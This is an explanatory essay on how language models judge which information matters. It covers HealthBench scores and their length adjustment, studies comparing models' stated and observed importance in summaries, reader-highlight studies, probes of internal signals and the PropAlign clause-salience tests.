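OpenAI reports scores on the full test and two versions of it. HealthBench Hard contains difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that OpenAI says two or more physicians validated. A newer test, *HealthBench Professional*, covers work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as advice on a patient's care, writing and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised each set of criteria over three rounds, which makes the criteria less dependent on one person's taste. But as with K-QA, the final criteria don't show how much the physicians disagreed beforehand.

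The table gives scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) for two versions of ChatGPT's model. The main scores are adjusted for length, with unadjusted scores in parentheses.

| | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol | Points lost per 500 extra characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 (50.9) | 55.0 (52.1) | 2.99 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 (21.3) | 31.4 (27.1) | 3.92 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 (94.6) | 95.5 (95.3) | 0.20 |
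| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 (40.7) | 54.0 (56.6) | 1.47 |

OpenAI adjusts the scores for length because a longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria. It ran several models at different levels of wordiness to estimate how much length helps. Answers of 2,000 characters keep their score, longer ones lose points and shorter ones gain them. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers on HealthBench averaged 1,514 characters, so the adjustment added 2.9 points.

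GPT-5.6 Sol's lead on HealthBench is 3.6 points with the length adjustment and 1.2 without it, so most of the reported gain comes from writing shorter answers. Shorter answers may be better for readers, but this part of the gain doesn't reflect better coverage of what physicians asked for. On HealthBench Professional, the lead is about 16 points with or without the adjustment.

Models meet nearly all the Consensus criteria but get only about half the points on the full test. This may be because many of the other criteria reflect a single physician's preferences, or because the Consensus criteria are more basic and physicians agree on them for that reason. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, but a second physician could review a sample of the criteria that models miss and say which ones matter.

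Newer models score higher on HealthBench Professional. The software company Vellum lists 63.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its launch and 60.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results on September 22, 2026, after finding it had set up the earlier tests incorrectly, so the launch figure may be out of date.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians' own answers scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional when it came out, even though the physicians had unlimited time and could search the web. Similarly, the volunteer in the 2005 TREC contest named fewer than a third of the nuggets an assessor considered vital. Physicians may disagree about what a good answer needs, or they may leave out things they would accept as important if asked. In the second case, the points a physician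 assigns to facts would give a different ranking from the answer the same physician writes.

Other researchers and OpenAI have extended the approach to mental health. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) is a subset of HealthBench that clinicians reviewed, and OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a new test the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts.

### Coverage and priorities

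A high score on these tests is good evidence that a model's answers cover what physicians value, if the judge model is reliable. It is weaker evidence about priorities. For example, two more answers about the baby's fever both score 41%. One tells the parent to see a doctor, asks about the temperature and suggests aspirin, for 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points. The other omits the most important advice, to see a doctor, but asks about the temperature and explains how to take it, for 5 + 2 = 7 points.

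Very high scores are even less informative about ranking. An answer scores 100% if it meets every positive criterion and no negative ones, so a model could rank the criteria in the opposite order from the physicians and still get full marks. The score doesn't show which advice the model would keep if it had room for only one sentence.

HealthBench's criteria would allow a more direct test. To measure stated importance, researchers could hide the points, ask a model to assign its own, and calculate the rank correlation with the physicians' points within each conversation. To measure observed importance, they could ask for answers of 100, 50 and 20 words and check whether the answers stop meeting the two-point criteria before the ten-point ones as they get shorter. A second set of physicians' points would show how high a correlation to expect.

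A high score may also partly reflect how the developers measure progress. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses and that their feedback becomes criteria for judging the company's models. A model developed this way may learn to include what usually scores well on those criteria, such as a warning about when to seek care, without being able to tell when that warning matters most.

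The closest evidence on priorities concerns choices between treatments and other recommendations, not between facts. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations that favor different values. They inferred the priorities of models and a panel of US physicians from their choices. The models often acknowledged values on both sides, but chose very consistently when asked repeatedly, even in cases that sharply divided the physicians. Chandak and colleagues warn that a single widely used model would spread its own priorities to many patients. The same could happen with facts if a model always ranked first a fact that only half of physicians would rank first.

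Patients did not help set the weights in K-QA or HealthBench. K-QA's questions come from patients, but physicians alone decided what the answers must include. Neither test includes patients' weights for the same statements, so it is unknown how closely patients and physicians would agree.

Patients would probably weight some statements differently from physicians. One K-QA user asked whether hydroxyzine, a drug for itching and anxiety, affects weight. This patient might care most about weight gain, while a physician might put drowsiness first because it makes driving dangerous. The physician may know of a risk the patient has never heard of, but may not know the patient's good reasons for caring about weight. Researchers could ask patients to weight the statements before and after a physician explains the consequences of each. Differences that disappear after the explanation would come from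 missing knowledge, and those that remain would more likely reflect what patients value.

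## What models keep as their summaries get shorter

In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues tested which information models keep when they have less room by having 13 models summarize the same texts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The information a model keeps in its shortest summaries ranks highest in observed importance for that model. A HealthBench score doesn't measure which advice a model would keep if it had room for only one sentence.

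The texts were 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 "related work" sections from papers on language technology, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. Trienes and colleagues chose unusual material so that the models would have seen few summaries of it in training. Each model wrote five summaries of every text at every length.

### From summaries to a ranking

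No single list of facts fits both a trial of a diabetes drug and a trial of a breathing exercise, so the team ranked questions that most texts of the same kind answer, such as what the main intervention was. The procedure had four steps.

1. GPT-4o read summaries of different lengths and wrote questions that they answered.
2. A clustering program grouped questions that asked for the same thing. The researchers merged overlapping groups by hand and kept one question from each. This left 21 questions for trials, 14 for language research, 13 for astrophysics and 10 for meetings.
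3. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each question from the full text, or reported that the text had no answer, and split the answer into short claims. An answer had about 6 or 7 claims for trials and 30 for meetings.
4. Another program checked which of these claims each summary supported.

The score for question *t* in summary *s* is then

$$f(t,s) = \frac{\text{claims in the answer to } t \text{ that } s \text{ supports}}{\text{claims in the answer to } t}$$

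In an invented example, the answer to a question about a trial's main intervention has four claims: patients took a new drug, the dose was 100 mg, they took it once a day, and treatment lasted 24 weeks. A 100-word summary that gives the drug, dose and duration scores 0.75. A 10-word summary that only names the drug scores 0.25. The question's observed importance at each length is the average score over all the trials that answer it.

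The models dropped information in a fairly clear order. In the trial summaries, the focus of the study and the condition being treated often appeared even at 10 words, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mostly in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 26% of the abstracts covered adverse effects, but summaries of those abstracts mentioned them consistently, so the models weren't just keeping what is common in trial reports.

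### The experts' ratings

To collect human ratings, Trienes and colleagues recruited 18 experts: three physicians for the trials and five graduate students or faculty members for each of the other fields. The experts imagined a typical reader in their field who would see only the summary. They then rated each question from 1 (they would exclude the information) to 5 (the summary should answer it among the first). Each question came with one example answer from a randomly chosen text.

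The experts often disagreed. The average Spearman correlation between two experts' ratings was 0.60 for meetings, 0.46 for trials, 0.26 for language research and 0.16 for astrophysics. When the five astrophysicists rated a question about the challenges or limitations a study addresses, they gave it 1, 1, 5, 2 and 4.

To measure stated importance, the team gave the models the same questions as the experts, with almost the same instructions. They correlated each model's ratings with each expert's and averaged the results. Using the experts' mean rating instead would have given higher correlations, because the mean is less noisy.

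The table gives the correlations by field. The random baseline replaces the model's summary with text picked at random from the document and cut to the same length.

| | Trials | Language research | Astrophysics | Meetings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per text | 290 | 459 | 703 | 10,837 | |
| Two experts | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o's stated importance and an expert | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
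| GPT-4o's observed importance and an expert | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o mini's observed importance and an expert | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B's observed importance and an expert | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Random text and an expert | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

GPT-4o's average for observed importance leaves out meetings, which were too expensive to run. In the other three fields, the random baseline averages 0.24, so GPT-4o's summaries matched the experts' priorities no better than randomly selected text did. The baseline probably scores above zero because authors repeat what matters. A trial abstract may give the main outcome in the results and again in the conclusion, so a random selection will often include it.

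Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average among the models, but its lead over the random baseline comes from astrophysics and especially meetings. Trienes and colleagues describe the match between models and people as weak in every field. That seems too harsh for meetings, where the four models with separately listed results scored 0.51 to 0.59, not far below the 0.60 agreement between two experts.

GPT-4o's stated importance did much better. In all four fields, it agreed with an expert more closely than two experts agreed with each other, which leaves limited room for a higher score.

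### Why ratings and summaries differ

A model's own ratings of importance are a poor guide to what it keeps in its summaries. The correlation between stated and observed importance was highest for GPT-4o mini, at 0.56. It was 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.12 for OLMo, the weakest model. The table shows some of Trienes and colleagues' examples, with observed importance rescaled from 1 to 5.

| Question | Observed | Stated | Experts' mean |
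|---|---|---|---|
| Trials: What is the main outcome? | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Trials: How did the treatment and control groups compare? | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Trials: What significant statistical results are there? | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Trials: What does the study imply or recommend? | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Astrophysics: What broader field does the study contribute to? | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

All three physicians rated the importance of the statistical results a 5, but the summaries often omitted them while including the recommendations. One physician, who thought readers should draw their own conclusions, gave the recommendations a 1. For most of these questions, the models' ratings fall between the importance implied by their summaries and the experts' ratings.

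It is tempting to conclude that a model knows what matters and fails to act on it. There are at least three other explanations.

The rating prompt instructed the model to think of a typical reader in the field who would see only the summary, but the summarization prompt specified only a summary within a word limit, not who would read it. An astrophysicist doesn't need to be told what broader field a paper belongs to, but a general reader might. Rerunning the summaries with the reader described in the prompt would show how much of the gap this difference explains.

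Rating and writing are also different tasks for people, so the same physicians might leave out the statistics too if they wrote 50-word summaries. No expert wrote summaries for this study, so we can't tell whether the gap is specific to models.

The third explanation is that the formula can favor answers with fewer claims. If a summary includes one claim from each of two answers, an answer with two claims scores 0.5 and an answer with ten scores 0.1. A list of statistical results probably splits into many claims, while a recommendation may be only one or two, so the recommendation would tend to score higher even if the summary gave both equal space. But the experts were told not to let an answer's length affect their ratings. Scoring each question by whether the summary contains the central claim of its answer would remove most of this problem.

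### Stability and sample size

Observed importance was almost identical between two runs of the same model, with an average correlation of 0.98. Trienes and colleagues take this as a sign that models have a strong internal sense of what matters, but two runs of the random baseline correlated at 0.92. Each question's score is an average over dozens of texts or more, so chance differences mostly cancel out regardless of what the summaries contain.

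When a model summarized the same text again, it repeated most of its choices about which claims to include. Krippendorff's alpha for these choices was about 0.80 for trials and 0.75 for the other fields. This agreement on individual claims is better evidence of consistency than an average, which can hide differences.

Stated importance looked less stable, with a correlation between two runs of 0.76 for GPT-4o and 0.20 for OLMo. The comparison is uneven because each run asked each question only once. By the usual formula for averaging noisy ratings, the means of two sets of five GPT-4o runs would correlate at about 0.94. Averaging several runs can therefore give a fairly steady stated ranking for a strong model.

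The small number of questions is a bigger problem. A correlation of 0.25 over 14 questions has a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.7. Averaging over experts and fields helps, but with only 58 questions in total, the differences between 0.35, 0.25 and the random baseline's 0.22 could easily be due to chance. The gap between GPT-4o's stated and observed importance (0.49 and 0.24 on average) is more convincing because it appears in all three fields where the team measured both. Llama 3.1 8B doesn't show the same gap, since its summaries matched the experts slightly better (0.34) than its ratings did (0.31).

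The team calculated observed importance from the 200-word summaries because these matched the experts best on average. That choice makes the models look slightly better. It also makes the trials an odd test, because 200 words is more than two-thirds of the average abstract and a model hardly has to choose what to keep. Llama 3.1 70B's lead over random text grows with the length of the texts, from −0.06 for trials and −0.04 for language research to 0.20 for astrophysics and 0.43 for meetings. Perhaps summaries reveal a model's priorities only when it has to leave out a lot. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the shorter trial summaries matched the physicians about as well as the 200-word ones. Four fields are also too few to establish a pattern.

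Finally, the experts rated kinds of information, not facts in a particular text. Adverse effects might deserve a 2 in a trial where a few patients had headaches and a 5 in one where patients died. A model that included the deaths in a ten-word summary and left out the headaches would be right both times, but its average score for adverse effects wouldn't show that. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a model picks the right facts from any one document.

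### Results from newer models

All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier. Nobody appears to have repeated the whole comparison, including the expert ratings, with newer models, but several studies from 2026 cover parts of it.

*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) used the same length-limit method on eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Kimi K3. The models answered 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, instead of summarizing texts. A professional debater had already written up to seven key points for each side. A key point counted as core if a model made it in at least half of its answers at every limit from 50 to 200 words.

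Between 13% and 22% of the key points were core, depending on the model. GPT-4o, the only model also tested in the 2025 study, was in the middle of the group at 19%. Models that repeated themselves more across answers had more core points, so Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan treat this share as a measure of stability, not of how selective a model is.

The points each of the eight models kept leaned libertarian on social questions and left on economic ones, by more than the slight imbalance in the list would produce. A reader of one short answer would be unlikely to notice this. The lean doesn't show that the models' priorities differ from people's, because the list gives the two sides roughly equal numbers of points without recording which ones people find most important, and nobody wrote human answers under the same limits.

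*Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026), a study of stated importance, seems at first to contradict Trienes and colleagues. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 to rank the sentences in 120 web documents by importance, and kept the top fifth. In each document, at least 12 readers had highlighted passages for their own use.

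Readers tend to highlight long sentences and ones near the beginning, so a model could match their choices just by favoring such sentences. To rule this out, Nakayashiki and Watanabe compared each popular sentence with unpopular ones of similar length and position in the same document. GPT-5.4 kept 38% of the popular sentences and 20% of their counterparts. With documents weighted equally, the gap was 20 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 21 for Claude Opus 5.

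On the 92 documents where the models could be compared with a single reader, one reader's highlights predicted the other readers' with a lead of 18 points. GPT-5.4 had the same lead, though the difference between it and the reader is uncertain by about 8 points either way. Claude Opus 5's lead was 23 points. Simple word-counting methods, one of them from 1958, had leads of 9 or 10 points, so about half of the models' success doesn't require much understanding of the text.

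Nakayashiki and Watanabe don't resolve the apparent conflict with the 2025 study, but the difference between stated and observed importance explains most of it. They asked models directly for a ranking, and GPT-4o also did well in the 2025 study when asked directly. The weak correlations in that study came from summaries. Nakayashiki and Watanabe's result is good evidence about stated importance in newer models, but it doesn't show that those models' summaries have improved.

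The lead was 16 points in a separate test when the researchers asked for the most important sentences to keep, but 7 when they asked which sentences a typical reader would highlight. A model's "stated importance" ranking therefore depends on how the question is worded. Both researchers work for Glasp, the company whose users made the highlights, and those users may not be typical readers.

Another drawback of direct questions is that they can produce less agreement between models. In *The Sum of All Summaries* (2026), which tests how models rank clauses, two newer models agreed with each other more when researchers inferred importance from their summaries instead of asking for it.

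Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found that people rated human summaries as more informative than those of GPT-5.4 and four other recent models. The gap widened when the team used newly written human summaries that the models could not have seen in training. This is the closest evidence on whether newer models choose content better when they write, but the ratings don't show whether the human summaries were more informative because they had more facts or better ones.

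### Counting the words that survive

In *What Matters to an LLM?*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to single words. (A different team tested 28 models on conversations.) They had seven models summarize 3,000 news articles, 819 English chats and 100 French call-center conversations at ten lengths, from 10 to 100 words in steps of 10. A word's importance is the share of the ten summaries that contain it, so a word in eight of them scores 0.8.

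This is much simpler than generating questions and checking claims, and it gives a separate ranking for each document. But it misses paraphrases. If one summary of the Mill Street notice says "boil tap water" and another says "don't drink from the faucet without heating it first," the method measures almost no overlap. It also gives some small words high scores. In one news example, "in" scored at least 0.9, alongside "court" and "Palestinian."

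Most words in the summaries appeared rarely. About half of the scores were 0.1, and only 6% to 8% were 0.8 or higher. Names and main events usually scored highest.

Zhou and colleagues then calculated how closely the models' word rankings correlated and mapped them so that similar rankings lie close together. The map also included human summaries and three older methods: taking the first words of the text, counting how often each word occurs, and TextRank, which scores words by their links to other words. The models formed a cluster well away from the older methods, and the human summaries lay in between.

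The human references may lie apart from the models because the rankings were made differently, which is a simpler explanation than models having moved past people. The human ranking comes from one reference summary per text, while each model's ranking combines ten summaries of different lengths. A single summary can only divide words into those it includes and those it leaves out, so it would probably lie some distance from the cluster even if a model had written it. Placing one model summary of the same length on the map would test this. Without that test, the map shows that the models resemble each other more than they resemble the human references, but not how much of the difference comes from models and people ranking importance differently.

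Models from the same family, such as Llama or Qwen, also tended to cluster together, and size mattered less. Trienes and colleagues found no consistent similarity within families when they compared models claim by claim. The findings may differ because the units of comparison did, since two models trained by the same company could use similar wording without choosing the same facts.

### Signals inside the model

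Zhou and colleagues also looked for signs of these choices inside the models before any summary had been written. To score a predicted ranking, they used normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which rewards putting important items near the top. In its usual form it is

$$\mathrm{nDCG@}k = \frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k}{\text{highest possible DCG@}k}, \qquad \mathrm{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

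where *g*ᵢ is the true importance of the item in place *i* of the predicted ranking, and *k* is the number of places that count. An item in first place counts in full, one in second place counts 63% and one in third place counts 50%.

Suppose a model writes ten summaries of the Mill Street notice. All ten include the warning, six include the dates and two include the cost, so the true importances are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2. A prediction that puts the dates first, the warning second and the cost third has a DCG of 0.6 + 0.63 + 0.1 = 1.33. The best possible order gives 1.0 + 0.38 + 0.1 = 1.48, so the prediction's nDCG is 0.90. Even the reverse of the best order gets 0.73, which is why an nDCG figure needs a baseline for comparison. With a long text, a prediction could score 0 if it filled the first ten places with words the model never uses.

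The first signal was attention. A language model has many small components called attention heads, which determine how much each word draws on the other words in the text. Zhou and colleagues added up the attention each word received as a model read the text. In the smallest Llama model, the best of 512 heads predicted which words would survive in summaries of chats with an nDCG@10 of 0.77. Nearly all the heads (505) scored at least 0.5, but so did TextRank (0.54), which doesn't look inside the model. The match was much weaker for news articles.

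Probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, did better. Those that used all of a model's layers reached an nDCG@10 of about 0.80 to 0.84 on both news and chats. Single-layer probes worked best on middle-to-late layers, such as around layer 32 of 48 in the largest Qwen model. Bigger models did not show a clearer signal than smaller ones.

To check that the probes weren't finding patterns in noise, the team also trained some on copies of the models with random weights. These probes scored only about 0.1 to 0.2 lower, and that gap is the part of the score that depends on what the models learned. A random network still carries information about each word's identity, which helps the probes because summaries tend to keep names and drop connecting words.

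This evidence is more relevant to ranking facts than the earlier probing studies of mathematical reasoning and spoken emphasis, because it concerns the content of a source text. It shows that a model's choices are partly predictable before it starts to write. It doesn't show that the internal signal matches human priorities better than the summaries do, since the probes were trained to predict the model's own choices. It also doesn't show that the signal causes those choices. To test that, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the summary changes, which Zhou and colleagues leave for future work.

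### Summaries of novels

Comparing human and model summaries of the same texts is fairer than comparing ratings with summaries. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) does this with 150 novels and their plot summaries on Wikipedia. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarized each novel with and without its full text, and with and without Wikipedia's advice on writing plot summaries. There was no word limit, so the test measures how writers divide their space, not what they keep when they have very little.

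Another model matched every summary sentence in the full collection to the chapters it describes, which is hard even for people. Two expert annotators had a kappa of 0.74 on four novels, and the model had an F1 of 0.80 against their agreed answers.

The human summaries covered the novels fairly evenly, while most of the models gave extra space to the ending. On a scale from 0 (the start of the book) to 1 (the end), the average position of the material was 0.54 for the human summaries and 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a difference of only about one chapter in a novel of average length. But the average understates the difference, because much of GPT-5.4's extra coverage was of the last part of the book.

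Less capable models also skipped more chapters. The human summaries left out 22% of chapters, Gemini 3.1 Pro's left out 24%, and a small Qwen model's left out 45%. GPT-5.4 skipped 17%, but its summaries were somewhat longer than the human ones.

The models favored the ending more when they were given the full text. When they had only the title and author, their average position was 0.53, close to the human figure. Hicke and colleagues note that the models probably saw these old novels in training. They may also have seen published summaries. If so, summaries written from memory could copy human priorities, while those written from the text would show more of the models' own priorities.

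The human pattern isn't necessarily right. Wikipedia's editors write for people who want the whole plot, while someone deciding whether to read the book would want less of the ending. Several editors also work on each article, which may even out the coverage. Chapters are also a coarse unit, because two summaries can each give the same chapter three sentences but describe entirely different events.

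The models' preference for endings probably depends on the genre. In the news articles that Zhou and colleagues used, the models favored material near the beginning, where journalists put the main facts. A novel's ending resolves what the earlier chapters set up, so giving it some extra weight may be reasonable.

Hicke and colleagues suspected that models lose track of the middle of a long text, and they examined the attention of one small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on four novels. For each summary sentence, they checked whether it described the chapter that received the most attention. It did in 86% to 95% of cases for *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, but in only 25% to 33% for *Rookwood*, which has 51. This may help explain why small models skip so many chapters. It is weaker evidence about the endings, because this model's average position was 0.54, the same as in the human summaries.

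## Asking models which clauses matter in the PropAlign study

Linguists at Georgetown University score each clause of a text from 0 to 5 by how many of five summaries draw on it, much as the Pyramid method weights facts. In their PropAlign study, published in October 2026, models did poorly at picking out the important clauses without the summaries, but about as well as people when they could see them. The good result reflects the models' ability to match text to a summary, and the poor result is weaker evidence about their judgment than it seems.

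### Scores for people and things

The documents come from GUM, a collection of English texts that Georgetown students annotate as part of a course. It covers 16 kinds of text, from news stories and travel guides to vlogs and courtroom transcripts, according to Georgetown University's *What's new in GUM?* (2025). *GUMSum* (Liu and Zeldes, 2023) sets the rules for summarizing them. A summary is one sentence of at most 380 characters that can replace reading the text. It should give the participants, time, place and manner of events, keep to the text's own wording and add nothing. For example, "Bank robbers plundered a vault and escaped" fails because it omits the time and place.

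*GUMsley* (Lin and Zeldes, 2024) used these summaries to label every person, place and thing in a document as salient or not. Annotators had to label items based only on whether the summary mentioned them, "regardless of subjective judgments about their importance". Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.98, and about 7% of the items counted as salient.

A year later, *GUM-SAGE* (Lin and Zeldes, 2025) replaced the yes-or-no label with a count of how many of five summaries mention an entity. For example, if the text were a biography of Albert Einstein, all five summaries would mention him, some might mention the physicist Niels Bohr, and probably none would mention Einstein's uncle Jakob. *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (Zeldes and Lin, 2025) found that the scores vary with the kind of text. People mentioned in the texts had the highest average score overall but came fourth in travel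 guides, behind places, plants and animals.

For GUM-SAGE, Lin and Zeldes also asked GPT-4o to pick out the salient items in a document and rate them from 1 to 5. Its ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.23 with the human-based scores, or 0.25 when the prompt included three examples. Scoring items by how early they appear gave 0.15. They then had models write five summaries of each document and counted which items those summaries mentioned. The correlation was 0.38 when they used a standard program for tracking references, and 0.54 when they used a more elaborate one that also drew on clues such as an item's type and position.

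The models' summaries predicted the human summaries better than GPT-4o's ratings did. Trienes and colleagues found nearly the opposite for GPT-4o, but they used human ratings as the standard instead of human summaries. Perhaps people and models agree best when both are tested the same way, whether by rating or by summarizing. The GUM-SAGE comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the summaries came from several models, whose quirks could cancel out, while the ratings came from one model at a time.

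### The pilot on clauses

Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine (2026), in *Not Worth Mentioning?*, extended the method to clauses. They chose clauses over whole sentences because the summaries used part of a sentence as often as all of it. Their pilot covers 3,779 clauses from 32 documents, two from each of 16 genres. "They called because you forgot it" counts as two clauses, and a heading counts as one.

Annotators take one summary at a time and mark every clause it draws on. In a news story about a lost government document, all five summaries mention that it turned up on an Ottawa street, so that clause scores 5. Three summaries give the date, so the dateline scores 3. None mentions that someone gave the document to the broadcaster CBC, so that clause scores 0.

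Two annotators agreed on 93% of these decisions, but most were an easy no, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.65. It rose to 0.84 when the researchers treated clauses with the same content as interchangeable and set aside disputes over loose matches. In one dispute, the summary mentioned a family, and the text introduced the mother twice, in "my mother twisting her hands" and "my father's wife with red eyes." Each annotator marked a different clause.

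About 72% of the clauses scored 0. Of the rest, the largest group appeared in only one summary, and each higher score had fewer clauses. By contrast, the largest group of people and things after the zeros was mentioned in all five summaries. Writers seem to largely agree on whom or what a text is about, but much less on what to report about them.

The five writers' choices still overlap more than they would by chance. The annotators' agreement figures imply that each summary draws on about 11% of the clauses. Five writers choosing at random would together use about 44% of the clauses, and five making identical choices would use 11%. The writers in the study together used 28%.

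The scoring rules are sensible for tracing where a summary's words came from, but they can give a high score to an unimportant clause. Conhaim and Zeldes's *Proposition Salience Guidelines* tells annotators to mark any clause that "triggers" words in the summary. Suppose a summary mentions Portugal, and the text names the country only in the clause "Portugal used to be easy living." That clause counts, even if the summary says nothing about easy living. A heading that reads "Section 1" counts if the summary begins with "This section." When a name appears only in clauses that the summary doesn't otherwise use, annotators mark the earliest one.

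### The three settings

The PropAlign paper, *The Sum of All Summaries*, reports tests of models on the pilot's 32 documents in three settings:

- **Direct questions.** The model sees only the document, split into numbered clauses, and lists those that "best describe the content of the document." A choice is correct if at least one of the five human summaries draws on that clause.
- **One summary.** The model also sees a human summary and lists the clauses that contribute to it.
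- **Five summaries.** The model does this for each of the five summaries, and the number of matches gives each clause a score from 0 to 5.

The team chose GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Sonnet 5 because they were recent, capable and affordable, and added Qwen-3.8-27B, a much smaller model. Sonnet 5 became the default for Claude's free users in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026). The team tested each model both without an example and with one annotated document of the same genre.

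To compare direct questions with matching, the team pooled the matches, counting a clause if the model linked it to any of the five summaries. The last column of the table gives the ratio of each list's length to the human list's length, which equals recall divided by precision.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, direct | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Claude, direct | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
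| Qwen, direct | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| GPT, direct with example | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Claude, direct with example | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, direct with example | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| GPT, summaries and example | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.32 |
| Claude, summaries and example | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 1.09 |
| Qwen, summaries and example | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 1.29 |
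| Two human annotators | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

### Judging importance and matching text

Only the direct questions test a model's own judgment. In the other settings, the model is given the summaries that determine the right answers, so it isn't surprising that Qwen with summaries outscored GPT and Claude without them.

One of the team's examples, from a second set of documents, shows how different the tasks are. The text is a conversation during a game of Risk, and the summary mentions that the game involves cards, so the annotators marked "How many cards do you have?" as a match. Someone asked to pick the most important parts of the conversation probably wouldn't choose that line. A model that can see the summary has a reason to choose it, but Claude missed it even with the summary.

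The human F1 of 0.70 also comes from matching clauses to a summary. Two annotators marked the clauses that a summary draws on, without having to decide what matters in the document, so the figure isn't a ceiling for models that answer without seeing a summary.

The published human score may also be the wrong one to compare with the pooled matching results. The team also scored every combination of clause and summary separately, which is harder because a model must link the clause to the correct summary. All three models scored 0.11 to 0.13 lower this way, with Claude at 0.60 and GPT at 0.56, but the published human precision, recall and F1 are identical to three decimal places in both comparisons. The human figures probably belong to the harder comparison, in which people clearly beat every model. If pooling raised the human score as much as it raised the models' scores, people would score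 about 0.8, and Claude's 0.71 would no longer match them.

The 0-to-5 scores look even weaker. With an example, Claude's scores were off by an average of 0.45 points and GPT's by 0.58, compared with 0.33 between annotators. But a program that gave every clause a 0 would be off by only about 0.55, because most clauses score 0. A measure that penalizes large errors more would make that program look worse. Qwen's average error was 0.52, partly by luck, because it often reached the right total by wrongly matching a clause to one summary and missing it in another.

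### Short lists and low scores

GPT's F1 on direct questions was 0.26, mostly because its lists were short. The prompt didn't specify how many clauses to choose. A typical document had about 30 clauses that at least one summary drew on, but GPT listed only about 7. Even if all 7 had been correct, its F1 would have been 0.36. A program that listed every clause in the document would have scored about 0.43, well above GPT and level with Claude.

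GPT's choices were quite good. About 74% of them appeared in at least one summary, compared with the 28% we would expect from random picks. With one example in the prompt, its lists became nearly four times as long and its F1 almost doubled, even though precision fell from 74% to 55%. If the longer lists contained everything on the shorter ones, about 48% of the added clauses appeared in a summary. This would fit a model that lists its best choices first, but the two prompts may not have produced lists that overlap this way.

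F1 also counts a clause from one summary the same as a clause from all five. GPT's 7 clauses might be the ones that every writer used, or a mixture. The team has both the lists and the scores, so it could check this without rerunning any model. Asking each model to rank all the clauses and correlating its ranking with the 0-to-5 scores would be better still, because list length would no longer affect the result.

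A fairer human comparison is the score a single summary writer would get on the direct question. A summary draws on about 11% of the clauses, and those clauses are all on the pooled list by definition. Its precision would therefore be 1, its recall about 0.40 and its F1 about 0.57. This F1 is inflated because the writer's own summary helped create the list, yet it is only slightly above the 0.50 and 0.52 that GPT and Claude scored with an example. The gap between the models' scores and 0.70 is therefore poor evidence that models are worse than people at judging which clauses matter.

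The team's main argument against direct questions is that models disagree when they answer them. On direct questions, the F1 agreement between GPT and Claude was 0.46 without an example and 0.64 with one. When the models had a human summary, it was 0.72 without an example and 0.77 with one. List length also distorts the 0.46 figure. Claude's lists in that condition were about 2.6 times as long as GPT's, so F1 could not have exceeded 0.56. Roughly 83% of GPT's choices were also on Claude's list, although Claude listed only about 15% of all clauses. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how many clauses to include.

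When given an example, GPT and Claude also agreed with each other more than either did with the human summaries. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, found the same pattern in a second study of readers' highlights, which compared only lists of equal length. In a typical document of 70 sentences, with 14 on each list, two readers shared 0.6 more sentences than expected after again allowing for position and length, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 2.8 more.

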